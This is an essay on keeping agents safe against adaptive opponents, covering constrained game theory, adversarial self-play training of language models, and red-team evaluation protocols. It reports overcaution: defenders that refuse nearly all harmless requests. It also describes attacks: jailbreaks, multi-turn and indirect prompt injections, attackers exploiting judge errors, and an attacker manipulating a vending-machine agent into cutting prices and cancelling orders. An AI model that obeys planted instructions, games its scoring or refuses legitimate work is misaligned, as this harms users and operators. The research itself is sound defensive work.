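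The opponent also chooses when to surprise the agent. It could avoid a harmful reply until the developer freezes the agent, and then use it in every game. The frozen agent would make the same mistake repeatedly, because it could no longer record the reply after seeing it the first time.

A limit on average cost is easier to guarantee. In *An Analog of the Minimax Theorem for Vector Payoffs* (1956), David Blackwell studied repeated games with several payoffs, such as a reward and a cost, and asked when a player can steer the average payoffs into a target region whatever the opponent does. If the region is convex, the player can do so exactly when, for every way the opponent might randomise, the player has a reply that puts the expected payoffs inside the region. The player need not know the opponent's policy in advance, because it can adjust its play as the averages change.

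At the junction, the agent can always keep the average cost within 0.05, since waiting has zero cost. A simple rule is to enter whenever the average cost so far is at most 0.05 and to wait otherwise. The total cost after $t$ meetings is then at most $0.05t+1$, whatever the driver does.

This rule protects the agent's safety but not its reward. A driver who knows the rule can rush exactly when the agent is about to enter, about once in 20 meetings, and yield the rest of the time. The agent then earns 0.19 per meeting. If it had always entered against the same moves, it would have earned 0.95 per meeting and stayed within the limit.

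Shie Mannor, John Tsitsiklis and Jia Yuan Yu studied how much reward an agent can guarantee in *Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints* (2009). They compare the agent with the best fixed policy that would have satisfied the constraint, given how often the opponent made each move. If the driver rushed a fraction $q$ of the time, that policy always enters when $q\le 0.05$. For higher $q$ it enters with probability $0.05/q$, until at $q=0.8$ entering no longer pays more than waiting. Its reward is

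$$r^*(q)=\begin{cases}1-q & \text{if } q\le 0.05,\\[2pt] 0.15+0.04/q & \text{if } 0.05<q\le 0.8,\\[2pt] 0.2 & \text{if } q>0.8.\end{cases}$$

Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu prove that an agent cannot always attain this reward, because it does not know what the opponent will do later. Suppose the driver rushes at random in about 40 of the first 425 meetings (9.4%) and yields in the next 575. The driver has then rushed in 4% of all 1,000 meetings, so always entering would have earned an average reward of 0.96 per meeting, with an average penalty of 0.04.

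During the first 425 meetings, however, the agent cannot tell that the driver will improve. To stay within its limit in case the rushing continues, it can enter only about 53% of the time, which earns 0.575 per meeting. After that it can earn at most 1. Its overall average is therefore at most

$$0.425\times 0.575+0.575\times 1\approx 0.82 .$$

For a single constraint, Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu show that the highest reward an agent can guarantee is the lower convex hull of $r^*$, the highest convex curve that never rises above it. At the junction, the hull begins with a straight line from $r^*(0)=1$ that just touches the curve $0.15+0.04/q$. If they touch at $q=t$, the line has the curve's slope there, $-0.04/t^2$, so

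$$1-\frac{0.04}{t}=0.15+\frac{0.04}{t},\qquad t=\frac{0.08}{0.85}\approx 0.094 .$$

The line is therefore about $1-4.516q$, which gives 0.819 at $q=0.04$. Beyond $t$ the hull and $r^*$ are the same.

| How often the driver rushed | Best safe reward in hindsight | Highest reward the agent can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 | 1 |
| 4% | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 9.4% | 0.575 | 0.575 |
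| 20% | 0.35 | 0.35 |

To reach the guarantee, the agent forecasts how likely the driver is to rush and plays the best safe policy for each forecast. The forecasts must be calibrated, meaning that when the agent forecasts 10%, the driver rushes about 10% of the time in the long run. The agent must also randomise, and the driver must not see the agent's choice before moving.

The 0.82 figure assumes the worst possible timing. Against a driver who rushes at random 4% of the time throughout, the agent's forecasts would settle near 4% and it would earn close to 0.96. An agent that had to commit in advance to one policy safe against every driver would earn only 0.238, so continuing to learn recovers most of the lost reward. The comparison with hindsight takes the driver's moves as given, so it does not measure policy regret.

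These results also assume that every meeting starts afresh, so the agent can make up for an early collision by being careful later. The sliding robot cannot do this once it has gone over the edge.

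## Language models trained against attackers that learn

A safety filter needs a list of everything the opponent can do, which is impossible for a language model because an opponent can send it any text. Several groups have therefore trained language models against attackers that also learn. These attackers are rewarded for making the model break a rule, whereas the Go adversaries were rewarded for winning, so the results are more direct evidence of whether safe behaviour survives an adaptive opponent.

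### Attackers that write text

A language model reads text and writes a reply. When it works as an agent, it can also use tools, for example to search the web, send an email or run a program. In a jailbreak, a user tries to get help that the developer has prohibited, such as instructions for making a weapon. A prompt injection is text meant to override instructions from someone with more authority. It is direct if a user types it, and indirect if an outsider plants it in something the agent will read.

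An indirect injection has much in common with an adversarial policy. The attacker can publish a web page or send an email, as anyone can, but cannot change the agent's software or its other instructions. Suppose an agent with policy $\pi$ is working on a task $x$ when it reads a text $y$ that the attacker wrote. The safety cost $c$ is 1 if the agent's action $a$ follows the planted instruction, and 0 otherwise. If $M$ is the set of texts the attacker could write, the worst-case cost is

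$$C(\pi)=\max_{y\in M}\ \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x,y)}\big[c(x,y,a)\big].$$

An attack success rate measures this cost only for the texts that one attacker found, so the worst case may be much higher.

Training a language model against an attacker only loosely matches a constrained game. The rules of Go determine who has won, but a program or another language model usually has to judge whether an answer was harmful, and that judge can be wrong. Most training methods also make safety part of the reward instead of setting a limit on violations. A model can also satisfy almost any safety rule of this kind by refusing every request.

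### One model in both roles

In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a single model to attack and defend itself, a method they call Self-RedTeam. Each round starts with a plain request, which is harmful half the time. Acting as the attacker, the model rewrites the request, either to disguise a harmful aim or to make a harmless request look suspicious. It then answers the rewritten request as the defender, without access to the attacker's private reasoning.

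A separate classifier labels whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful and whether the answer was a refusal. The defender is rewarded for giving harmless answers, refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The attacker's reward is the opposite, apart from small terms that keep its output in the right format and stop it from changing the aim of the original request.

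Liu, Jiang and colleagues mainly compare self-play with training a defender on a fixed collection of attacks. For Qwen2.5-14B, a model with 14 billion parameters, they report an overall safety gain of 17.33% from self-play. The gain varied between test sets. On WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful requests, the failure rate was 37.2% after self-play and 50.5% after training on fixed attacks. On another set of jailbreaks, the rates were nearly equal, at 10.6% and 10.4%.

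Both defenders were also trained on ordinary conversation to keep them useful. Without that training, self-play cut the WildJailbreak failure rate to 27.2%, but the model's win rate against GPT-4o on everyday instructions fell from 37% to 21%.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues also tested three Qwen2.5 models against published attack methods that adapt to the model they are attacking. X-Teaming uses other language models to plan and carry on a whole conversation, while PAIR and AutoDAN repeatedly revise a single message. The table shows attack success rates before and after self-play.

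| Model size | X-Teaming | PAIR | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 88% → 62% | 29.7% → 14.8% | 51.8% → 45.2% |
| 7 billion | 88% → 80% | 30.5% → 18.5% | 55.5% → 33.6% |
| 14 billion | 76% → 66% | 21.8% → 10.8% | 17.0% → 10.5% |

The defenders had not trained against any of these methods, so some of what they learned carried over to new attacks. But the multi-turn attack still succeeded most of the time against every model. In the training game, the attacker sent one message and the defender sent one reply, so the defender never practised against an attack spread over a conversation.

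### Refusing everything

A language model that refuses every request is safe but useless, like an agent that always waits at the junction. Liu, Jiang and colleagues compared Self-RedTeam with an existing defence, LLM-LAT. LLM-LAT almost eliminated harmful answers, but on Llama-3.1-8B the share of harmless requests that the model answered fell from 92.4% to 0.4%. With Self-RedTeam, the share was 94.8%.

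A proof of safety may not rule out this problem. Liu, Jiang and colleagues prove that at a Nash equilibrium of a simplified version of their game, the defender responds safely to every prompt. They assume that a refusal scores zero and an unsafe answer scores below zero, so the defender can guarantee itself zero by always refusing. If some prompt produced a negative score, the attacker would send it, and the defender would do better by refusing.

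But a defender that refuses everything can also be part of an equilibrium. If the attacker always sends a prompt for which refusal is the best response, the defender scores zero by refusing and cannot do better. The attacker has no reason to switch prompts either, because no prompt can push a defender that always refuses below zero.

*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition of equilibrium, in which the defender must respond as well as possible to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. This rules out the defender that always refuses, provided that helping with a harmless request scores higher than refusing it. Both theorems describe behaviour at equilibrium, but neither shows that training a real language model will reach one.

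The training reward can also allow blanket refusal. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains one model as both attacker and defender, using only harmful goals. The defender's reward depends only on how harmful its answer is, so a model that refused everything would get the maximum reward. The defender based on Qwen2.5-7B failed against only 1.3% to 3.0% of attacks by six methods, but those figures are hard to interpret without knowing how many harmless requests it would refuse.

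Recent system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, cover both kinds of error. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics but gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra improved on its predecessor in both respects. OpenAI's result is better evidence of progress, because a developer can usually reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other.

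### What a learning attacker adds

Self-RedTeam compares a self-play defender, which faces an attacker that learns, with a defender trained on a fixed collection of attacks. The self-play defender also sees newly written attacks throughout training, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the attacker's learning from the effect of new attacks. *AgentSafeEvo* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) separates them by training its baseline defender against a frozen attacker that keeps writing new attacks but never improves.

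The attacker in *AgentSafeEvo* constructs a whole task for a tool-using agent, including the user's request, the tools and the results they return. The attacker and defender are separate copies of Qwen3-8B. The table shows attack success rates on two sets of tests that neither model generated.

| Defender's training | Agent-SafetyBench | MCP Security Bench |
|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 49.1% | 60.4% |
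| Frozen attacker | 31.0% | 38.6% |
| Learning attacker | 22.9% | 32.9% |
| Learning attacker, weighted tasks | 17.8% | 31.3% |

The weighting in the last row gives more influence to tasks where the defender's results vary between attempts, since the defender learns little from tasks where every attempt scores the same. Most of the improvement came from training against an attacker, even a frozen one. Letting the attacker learn added a further 8 percentage points on the first benchmark and 6 on the second. On a third, AgentDojo, the full method's result was 6.2%, barely better than the 6.7% with the frozen attacker.

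*AgentSafeEvo* rewards the defender with a weighted sum of safety and task completion instead of making safety a constraint. The defender gains 1 for staying safe and 1 for doing the legitimate part of the task, and loses 1 for failing at either. A defender that completes the task but leaks private data therefore scores zero, the same as one that leaks nothing but doesn't complete the task.

Wen and colleagues also compared frozen and learning attackers, with a less obvious result. In *MAGIC*, the attacker and defender are separate models that take turns training. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B. The harmless requests in the third column look suspicious because an attacker has reworded them, while those in the last column are plainly worded.

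| Defender's training | Disguised harmful requests: attack success | Disguised harmless requests answered | Plain harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attacker | 12.7% | 49.6% | 99.6% |
| Frozen attacker | 12.7% | 91.6% | 81.2% |
| Learning attacker | 19.8% | 96.8% | 94.5% |

The defender trained against the learning attacker failed most often on harmful requests, but it refused far fewer harmless ones. A comparison based only on attack success would have favoured training with no attacker, even though the resulting model refused half of the harmless requests that looked suspicious.

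These percentages also depend on the judge used. Wen and colleagues report that their defender failed on 1.9% of harmful requests from the HarmBench test set in their original wording, as judged by Qwen3Guard, the classifier that had also supplied its training reward. In a separate evaluation judged by GPT-4o, the rate was 13.4%. The two evaluations gave similar failure rates for the original model, at 25.0% and 25.6%.

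Other differences between the evaluations probably contributed to the gap, even if the defender had also learned to satisfy one particular judge. The 7-billion-parameter Self-RedTeam model, which was trained with a different classifier, showed a similar gap (4.7% and 19.4%). Whatever the cause, comparing failure rates across papers is risky.

### GPT-Red

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest experiment of this kind, in which OpenAI trained an attacker with about as much compute as it used for the reinforcement learning of its recent GPT-5 models.

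A training round starts with an ordinary task, such as researching a question or editing code, and one web page, file or tool result where an outsider's text could enter. The attacker, GPT-Red, receives a goal, such as making the defender leak private data, and may change only that page, file or result. It tests drafts on the defender, sees the results and submits a final version. It gets no reward if automatic checks find that it changed anything it wasn't allowed to. The defender then continues the task with the attack in place. GPT-Red earns reward if the attack works, and the defender earns reward for resisting it and finishing the task.

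Training a model against an attacker that learns also trains the attacker to exploit errors in the scoring. Wallace and colleagues describe attackers that made requests for which the scoring program, applying a rule literally, would count any reasonable reply as a violation, though no sensible person would.

A smaller experiment on direct injections compared defenders trained against three kinds of attacker: a frozen model, a frozen model that could test its drafts on the defender, and a model that learned during training. The learning attacker produced the fastest improvement and the most robust final defender. The frozen attacker with test access could already adapt through search, so the comparison suggests that defenders learn more from an attacker that also updates its weights.

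However, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of strategies when it had only one defender to attack. Similarly, in Self-RedTeam, an attacker trained against a fixed defender used the same tactic in 86.3% of its attacks. When the defender learned too, no tactic made up more than 30% of attacks.

OpenAI's remedy was to train the attacker against many defenders that were robust to different attacks, so that no single strategy would beat them all. This applies population-based training to the attacker instead of the defender. In one test, Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders and replayed the attacks it found for each against the other eight. The attacks did not always transfer, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each defender's particular weaknesses.

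After it finished training GPT-Red, OpenAI used the model's attacks to help train GPT-5.6. The released GPT-5.6 was therefore not one of the defenders that had learned alongside GPT-Red. The table shows how it performed against attacks that were new to it in different ways.

| Test of GPT-5.6 | What was new | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks recorded in a 2025 public competition | People had written the attacks | 0% |
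| GPT-Red attacking in the same competition's scenarios | The scenarios and goals | Under 4% |
| Held-out attacks, datasets and a whole domain | The strongest half of GPT-Red's attacks, some sets of tasks, and all agentic coding | 11% to nearly 50% |

The last row looks much worse partly because OpenAI chose some of those attacks because they had worked best on another model, and trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half. Scoring errors also make a perfect result impossible on some tests. The recorded human attacks, by contrast, are fixed, so the people who wrote them could not adjust them to GPT-5.6.

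OpenAI's announcement post, *GPT‑Red* (2026), reports a failure rate of 0.05% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the main version of the model, on GPT-Red's direct injections. For indirect injections, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives later figures of 3.77% for Sol and 3.32% and 2.94% for two other versions. These are averages over attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not estimates of how often attackers will succeed against real users.

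OpenAI ran all of these tests itself. The attacker in the exercise with the under-4% result had also produced attacks for GPT-5.6's training, so the exercise tested the model in new scenarios against a familiar opponent. In Go, defenders that had learned to beat familiar adversaries still lost many games to new ones.

The average success rate per attempt is also a poor guide to how often an attacker who keeps trying will succeed. VentureBeat reported that when Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, used a computer through its graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the attacker succeeded within 200 attempts in 78.6% of cases. If the attempts had been independent, success within 200 would have been almost certain, so the model seems to have reliably resisted in some cases, while in others repeated attempts eventually succeeded.

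### A new attacker for the finished defender

The Go experiments suggest a demanding test, which is to freeze the final defender and train a new adversary against it. None of the work on language models described here appears to include this test, though it does include several weaker ones.

Wen and colleagues tested the final *MAGIC* defender against attackers saved at different stages of training and against published methods that search for a weakness. With one of these methods, X-Teaming, at least one of ten strategies worked on 85.4% of harmful requests, compared with 94.9% against the original model.

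Wang, Wen and colleagues ran a similar comparison across stages, using 100 starting points held out of training. Their final attacker succeeded 92.6% of the time against the original model and 49.8% against the final defender. Although this attacker had trained alongside the defender, the result still implies that the defender's worst-case failure rate is at least 49.8%.

*MaMa* (Nöther, Singla and Radanovic, 2026) comes closer to a fresh attack, although its adversary never trains. One model designs a team of language-model agents, including each agent's role, tools and lines of communication. An adversary then takes over one agent by rewriting its instructions, tries 25 attacks and reports the five most harmful. The designer revises the team, and the adversary starts a new search against each new design.

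A judge rated safety under the five strongest attacks from 1 to 5, where 5 is safest.

| Team's task | Initial design | Final design | Final design, different attacker model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 1.66 | 3.81 | 4.13 |
| Personal assistant | 1.53 | 3.75 | 3.86 |
| Financial articles | 2.46 | 4.26 | 4.26 |
| Writing code | 3.20 | 4.63 | 4.00 |

The final designs also resisted attacks with a specific target, which Nöther and colleagues scored with fixed rules. In travel planning, for example, attacks succeeded 17% of the time against the final design and 56% of the time against a team with standard safeguards. Many of the final designs required one agent to request a risky action, another to draft it and a third to approve it. Most teams stayed fairly safe with up to three compromised agents, but safety often fell steeply with more than three.

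This is some of the missing evidence on how a hostile teammate affects safety, and it shows a defence that does not depend on any single model recognising an attack. But 25 attempts by a model not trained for the task is a small search. Nöther and colleagues found that more attempts rarely produced more harmful attacks, although the Go adversary also made little progress for a long time before it found a strategy that worked.

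### Whether scale is closing the gap

The most optimistic reading of these results is that larger attackers and more varied training will eventually leave few weaknesses to exploit. OpenAI's models have become more robust with each release, and GPT-5.6 resisted many attacks in agentic coding, which OpenAI had left out of its robustness training. Later versions of GPT-Red were also better than earlier ones against nearly every version of the defender, so the attacker was improving and not just cycling through strategies.

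Anthropic says that Claude Mythos 5 achieved the best result so far on a prompt-injection benchmark from Gray Swan, an outside company. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI retested Astra on jailbreaks found in earlier rounds of testing and ran new rounds with its latest automated attackers. The new rounds are better evidence than the retests of how Astra would withstand unknown adversaries, especially if the automated attackers could adapt to it.

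The opposing view is that such training protects a model mainly against the kinds of attack it includes. The high success rates of multi-turn attacks on Self-RedTeam and MAGIC support this view. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-Red has had less training on images, multi-turn attacks and jailbreaks, and that people may find kinds of attack it would not generate.

GPT-Red's success is further evidence for this view. OpenAI had used earlier versions of the attacker to help train its models from at least GPT-5.3 onwards. GPT-Red then trained against models up to and including GPT-5.5 and found working attacks on all of them, even those trained to resist its predecessors. GPT-5.6 has so far been tested against the generation of attackers it trained on, so its low failure rates do not show that it would resist the next one.

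*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), an outside study of Anthropic's models, found a similar difference between fixed and adaptive attacks. It tested Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with 7,826 harmful requests, and counted a success only if at least four of five judge models agreed. Fixed disguises, such as codes and role-play, almost never worked. Nearly all the successes came from attackers that rewrote their prompts after each refusal, usually within one or two revisions. These attackers adapted through search, not through training against the models.

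The cost of training a new attacker may protect a model for a while, since few outsiders could afford a training run as large as GPT-Red's. But an attacker can practise on a cheaper substitute for its target. OpenAI had GPT-Red practise on a simulation of an AI agent that ran a vending machine in the company's office. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red then got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancel someone else's order.

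The attacker in *AgentSafeEvo* trained only against a model with 8 billion parameters, but the training also raised its success rate against the much larger Llama-3.3-70B from 43.7% to 80.7%, and against GPT-5 from 12.3% to 22.5%.

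## Tests that would reveal the degradation

A developer can freeze an agent and train a new opponent to make it break its rule, but if the opponent fails, the result is hard to interpret.

Suppose a tester trains $k$ adversaries $\hat\mu_1,\dots,\hat\mu_k$ against a policy $\pi$. Each belongs to the set $M$ of allowed opponents, so none can cause more safety cost than the worst opponent in that set:

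$$\max_{i\le k}J_c(\pi,\hat\mu_i)\;\le\;\max_{\mu\in M}J_c(\pi,\mu)=C(\pi).$$

The highest cost the tester finds is therefore a lower bound on the worst-case cost. More training can raise this bound, but only a proof or an exhaustive calculation can show that no opponent would do more damage.

The more likely a search is to find a serious weakness if one exists, the more a failed search should reassure the developer. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent has a serious weakness. If a search that would find such a weakness 90% of the time finds nothing, the developer's estimate should fall to 9%. If the search would find it only 20% of the time, the estimate should fall only to 44%.

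### Approximate best responses

In a small game, a computer can calculate the best response to a policy exactly by working through every possible course of play. Go and full-sized poker are too large for this, so Timbers and colleagues train an approximate best response instead. Like the adversaries trained against KataGo, their algorithm, ISMCTS-BR, combines search with a neural network and uses the frozen agent's policy to predict its replies. In card games, it also uses that policy to infer which hidden cards the agent is likely to hold. A tester without access to the policy can train an imitation of it, which gives a weaker response but still a valid lower bound.

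Timbers and colleagues first tried the method on opponents that play at random. It won at least 95% of the available reward in 11 of 13 games and 90% in the other two. They then tried it in seven small games against partly trained strategies that were approaching equilibrium, and it won between 94.9% and 99.9% of what an exact best response would win.

They also used it on two Go programs trained with the AlphaZero method, which learns by self-play. One program won 77% of its games against the other, but lost about 40% of its games to an opponent trained against it. The other program lost only about 20% to the opponent trained against it. A developer who chose between the programs by playing them against each other would have picked the one that looked more exploitable.

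Changing how the exploiters trained had a much larger effect. At first, they faced programs that simulated 800 lines of play before each move. Timbers and colleagues then started the exploiters against programs that simulated a single line, and increased the number in stages to 800. The exploiters won about 90% of their games after this training, although the Go programs had not changed. The original win rates of 20% and 40% therefore greatly understated the weakness of both programs, and the difference between them may have come partly from the search.

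A general method can also miss weaknesses that a specialised one finds. The general method ISMCTS-BR won 1.26 big blinds (fixed compulsory bets) per hand from a reconstruction of Slumbot, a strong poker program. An older method designed for poker had won 0.52 to 0.76 big blinds per hand in its unrestricted form, but about 4 when researchers made it play passively until the third round of betting. The two methods faced slightly different versions of Slumbot and used different sets of bets, but ISMCTS-BR probably missed much of the weakness.

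*How Much Due Diligence Before You Bid?* (Naboulsi, 2026) measures how small a weakness a learned best response can detect in a simulated auction where two bidders compete to buy a company. Naboulsi mixed a near-equilibrium strategy with random bidding in different proportions to create policies of known exploitability, then trained a best response to each.

| True exploitability | Estimate from the learned best response |
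|---|---|
| 0.900 | 0.903 |
| 0.043 | 0.039 |
| 0.020 | 0.011 |
| 0.0037 | 0.001 |

Sampling noise puts the first estimate slightly above the true value, so a measured lower bound also has a margin of error. The method missed much of the weakness below about 0.04, and this threshold rose to about 0.10 when each bidder had three pieces of private information instead of one.

Naboulsi then used the method on an auction with eight pieces of information per bidder, which is too large for an exact calculation. The estimate was 0.071 for a naive bidder and zero for the trained policies. Naboulsi concludes that the trained policies are much less exploitable than the naive bidder, but does not claim that they are at equilibrium. The conclusion assumes that their weaknesses are no harder to find than the naive bidder's.

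Random bidding also spreads mistakes over every situation, so almost any search will find them. KataGo's weakness involved a shape that rarely arises in normal play. A harder test would be to plant a narrow flaw in an agent, such as a mistake it makes in one game in 10,000, and see whether the search finds it.

### What the attacker may remember

In tests of language models, researchers can easily change what an attacker knows and how often it may try. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) does this with Security Arena, a set of 21 simulated tasks such as drafting replies to customers or reviewing research papers. The attacker controls one part of what the defender reads and wins if the defender's output breaks a fixed rule, for example by revealing a password. The attacker has up to 15 rounds and sees its earlier attempts and the defender's replies. The defender remembers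 nothing from earlier rounds.

Three models played both roles in every combination, with five battles for each task and pairing, for a total of 945 battles. None of the three is now its developer's newest model. The attackers adapted by revising their text, not by training. The table shows how often they had succeeded by each round.

| Rounds counted | Claude Opus 4.6 defending | GPT-5.4 defending | Gemini 2.5 Pro defending |
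|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

A one-round test would have missed nearly every failure. The attackers' success rates were still rising when the battles ended after 15 rounds, so an attacker with more rounds would probably succeed more often.

Extra rounds would help even an attacker that learns nothing, because it gets more chances. To isolate the effect of learning, Jain and colleagues ran three of the tasks with two kinds of attacker, each allowed 15 attempts. Attackers that could see their earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 battles, and attackers that couldn't won none of 36. The true success rate of the second group could still be almost 10%, but the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. A test that sends the same number of attacks, without letting each build on the earlier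 ones, would therefore miss much of the risk.

The defender's memory also affects how often attackers win. In another experiment, attackers won 31 of 54 battles (57%) against defenders with no memory and 17 of 54 (31%) against defenders that remembered earlier rounds. When Jain and colleagues rewrote the attacker's instructions to suit a defender with memory, the attacker won only 8 of 54 (15%). A well-designed attacker should do at least as well with accurate information as without it, so the new instructions were probably less effective, and 31% is a better estimate than 15% of the worst case for a defender with memory. An attacker that can open a new session can also remove the benefit of memory, so a tester should try defenders both with and without it.

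### Several attackers and several tasks

Jain and colleagues report that three attackers together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best single attacker, in three times as many battles. This is weak evidence that different attackers find different weaknesses. The pooled counts of 25, 30 and 53 equal the total successes against each defender, so every successful attack counted as distinct. A single attacker would therefore have found more distinct attacks in three times as many battles.

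Counting the tasks on which each defender failed is more informative. Opus, attacking alone, found failures on 7 tasks against itself, 8 against GPT-5.4 and 9 against Gemini. The three attackers together found failures on 7, 9 and 12 tasks, respectively.

One task, in which the defender plays a merchant in a game, shows why a second attacker is useful and why five battles are too few. In two experiments, Opus lost all 20 battles in which it attacked GPT-5.4, while GPT-5.4 won 3 of 5 when attacking itself. Opus also lost its first 5 battles against Gemini, but won 10 of 15 in a later experiment. A tester who stopped after the first 5 would have wrongly concluded that Opus could not find this weakness in Gemini.

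Averages across tasks can hide severe weaknesses. Opus and GPT-5.4 had similar overall failure rates. But when Jain and colleagues ran more battles on a task that involved protecting an earlier user's password, Opus failed in 30 of 60 and GPT-5.4 in 6. On a task about forged review scores, Opus never failed in 60 battles, while Gemini failed in 26. An attacker who can choose the task will choose the defender's worst one, so a tester should report results for each task separately.

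The results also depend on the scoring rule. The main rule counted 108 successes in the 945 battles, and a broader rule that searched the defender's whole output counted 152. On one task about confidential business information, the count rose from 0 to 24 out of 45. Some of the additional cases only repeated text that the attacker had supplied, so neither count is clearly right. Testers need to read a sample of the transcripts, including some that the scoring program marked as safe.

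### Replaying attacks that worked before

A low-effort way to test a new or repaired agent is to replay old attacks. Jain and colleagues call their version frozen replay, because the attacker can no longer respond to the defender. They ran 62 successful attack sequences three times each against each of three models. The replays succeeded in 125 of 186 trials (67%) against the model the sequence had originally beaten, and in 44 of 372 (12%) against the other two.

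About a third of the replays failed against an unrepaired model, so one failed replay is poor evidence that a repair worked. An attack that succeeds two times in three will fail three times in a row by chance about 4% of the time.

Because attacks have a low success rate against other models, testing a model with attacks collected against a different one can make it look much safer than it is. Attacks do sometimes transfer, but not equally in both directions. Attacks that had beaten GPT-5.4 worked against Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, about as often as against GPT-5.4 itself, while those that had beaten Gemini worked against GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114.

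Testing with old attacks can be just as misleading after a model is updated. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes a test of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model resisted known prompt injections much better than its predecessor, and the strongest of them succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model on one set of tasks and tried them on held-out tasks. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

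Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, found the same limitation in simulated humanoid robots that had to stay standing. Restarting each robot from the positions that had made it fall during training usually revealed a failure sooner than random testing did. But one of the five robots had learned to handle all of those positions and still fell from others, so this test would never have revealed its remaining weakness.

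### A protocol

These results suggest the following procedure.

1. **Freeze the agent.** Include any safety filter, memory or monitoring it will have in use. Before testing, write down the cost limit, what counts as a violation, and what opponents may do, see and remember.

2. **Measure safety cost against the training opponents.** Record the cost for each opponent separately, then add some unfamiliar opponents that do not adapt. Without these baselines, the tester can't tell how much adaptation adds. Good results at this stage prove little, since *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) warns that tests against fixed opponents can reward brittle agents.

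3. **Train new adversaries from several starting points.** Reward some for winning and others for causing safety cost, limited to harm that the agent could have avoided. Vary the training method too. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) uses three methods to look for a best response, takes the most successful, and treats the result as a lower bound. The highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high, so choose the best adversary on one set of episodes and measure it on another.

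4. **Raise the adversaries' budget until results level off.** Keep doubling the training until two doublings in a row make no clear difference, and publish the whole curve. Then change the training schedule, because the Go exploiters improved greatly when they started against weaker versions of their targets. Run the same search on an agent with a planted flaw to check that it can find one.

5. **Swap adversaries between runs.** Train the agent again from a different random start, and test each adversary against both copies. If an adversary harms both equally, the weakness probably comes from the training method. If it harms only its own target, the other copy needs its own search.

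6. **Retest after every patch.** Replay the old adversaries to check that the repair works, then train new ones. *NashPG* (2025) follows this practice in large games, training a new exploiter from scratch against each saved version of a policy. Use the same search budget each time, or a change in the result may reflect the search and not the agent.

7. **Compare the agent with a cautious reference policy.** This helps to separate avoidable violations from those that no policy could prevent.

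8. **Report reward and usefulness beside safety cost.** Otherwise, an agent that does almost nothing may look like the best one.

The reference policy should be simple enough for the tester to prove an upper limit $u$ on its worst-case cost. Training adversaries against it would give only a lower bound, and if they missed its worst failures, the tested agent would look worse by comparison than it really is. With a proven limit, the agent's avoidable violation $A(\pi)$ satisfies

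$$A(\pi)\ge J_c(\pi,\hat\mu)-u,$$

where $\hat\mu$ is the most damaging adversary found. This holds because the safest possible policy has a worst-case cost no higher than the reference's.

### A worked example

Suppose a robot competes with another robot to deliver orders in a warehouse. Each episode is one order, and the safety constraint allows the robot to collide in at most 2% of episodes. Against its training opponents, it has no collisions in 300 episodes.

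If the true collision rate were $p$ and the episodes were independent, the chance of seeing no collisions would be $(1-p)^{300}$. This falls to 5% at

$$p=1-0.05^{1/300}\approx 0.0099,$$

so the tester can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. For any large number of episodes $n$, the limit is roughly $3/n$. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the same rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication.

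The 1% limit applies only to the mix of opponents the robot faced in those 300 episodes. The table shows invented results for the rest of the protocol, in which the tester chooses the best adversary of each kind and then runs fresh episodes against it.

| Robot | Opponent | Collisions in 300 episodes | Orders delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Training opponents | 0 | 94% |
| Original | Unfamiliar opponents that do not adapt | 3 | 92% |
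| Original | Adversary rewarded for winning | 5 | 58% |
| Original | Adversary rewarded for collisions | 12 | 88% |
| Original | Same reward, twice the training | 33 | 86% |
| Original | Same reward, four times the training | 36 | 86% |
| Patched | The adversary that caused 36 collisions | 1 | 81% |
| Patched | New adversary, four times the training | 24 | 74% |

The adversary rewarded for winning does the most damage to deliveries but causes collisions in only 1.7% of episodes, which is within the limit. A tester who used only that adversary would have passed the robot. The adversary that causes the most collisions does so in 12% of episodes, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 16%, so the robot clearly violates its constraint. Unfamiliar opponents cause collisions in only 1% of episodes, which suggests that most of the increase comes from adaptation.

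The last doubling of training raised collisions only from 33 to 36, which could easily be chance. The search seems to have levelled off, but a longer one might still find a much stronger attack, as happened in Go.

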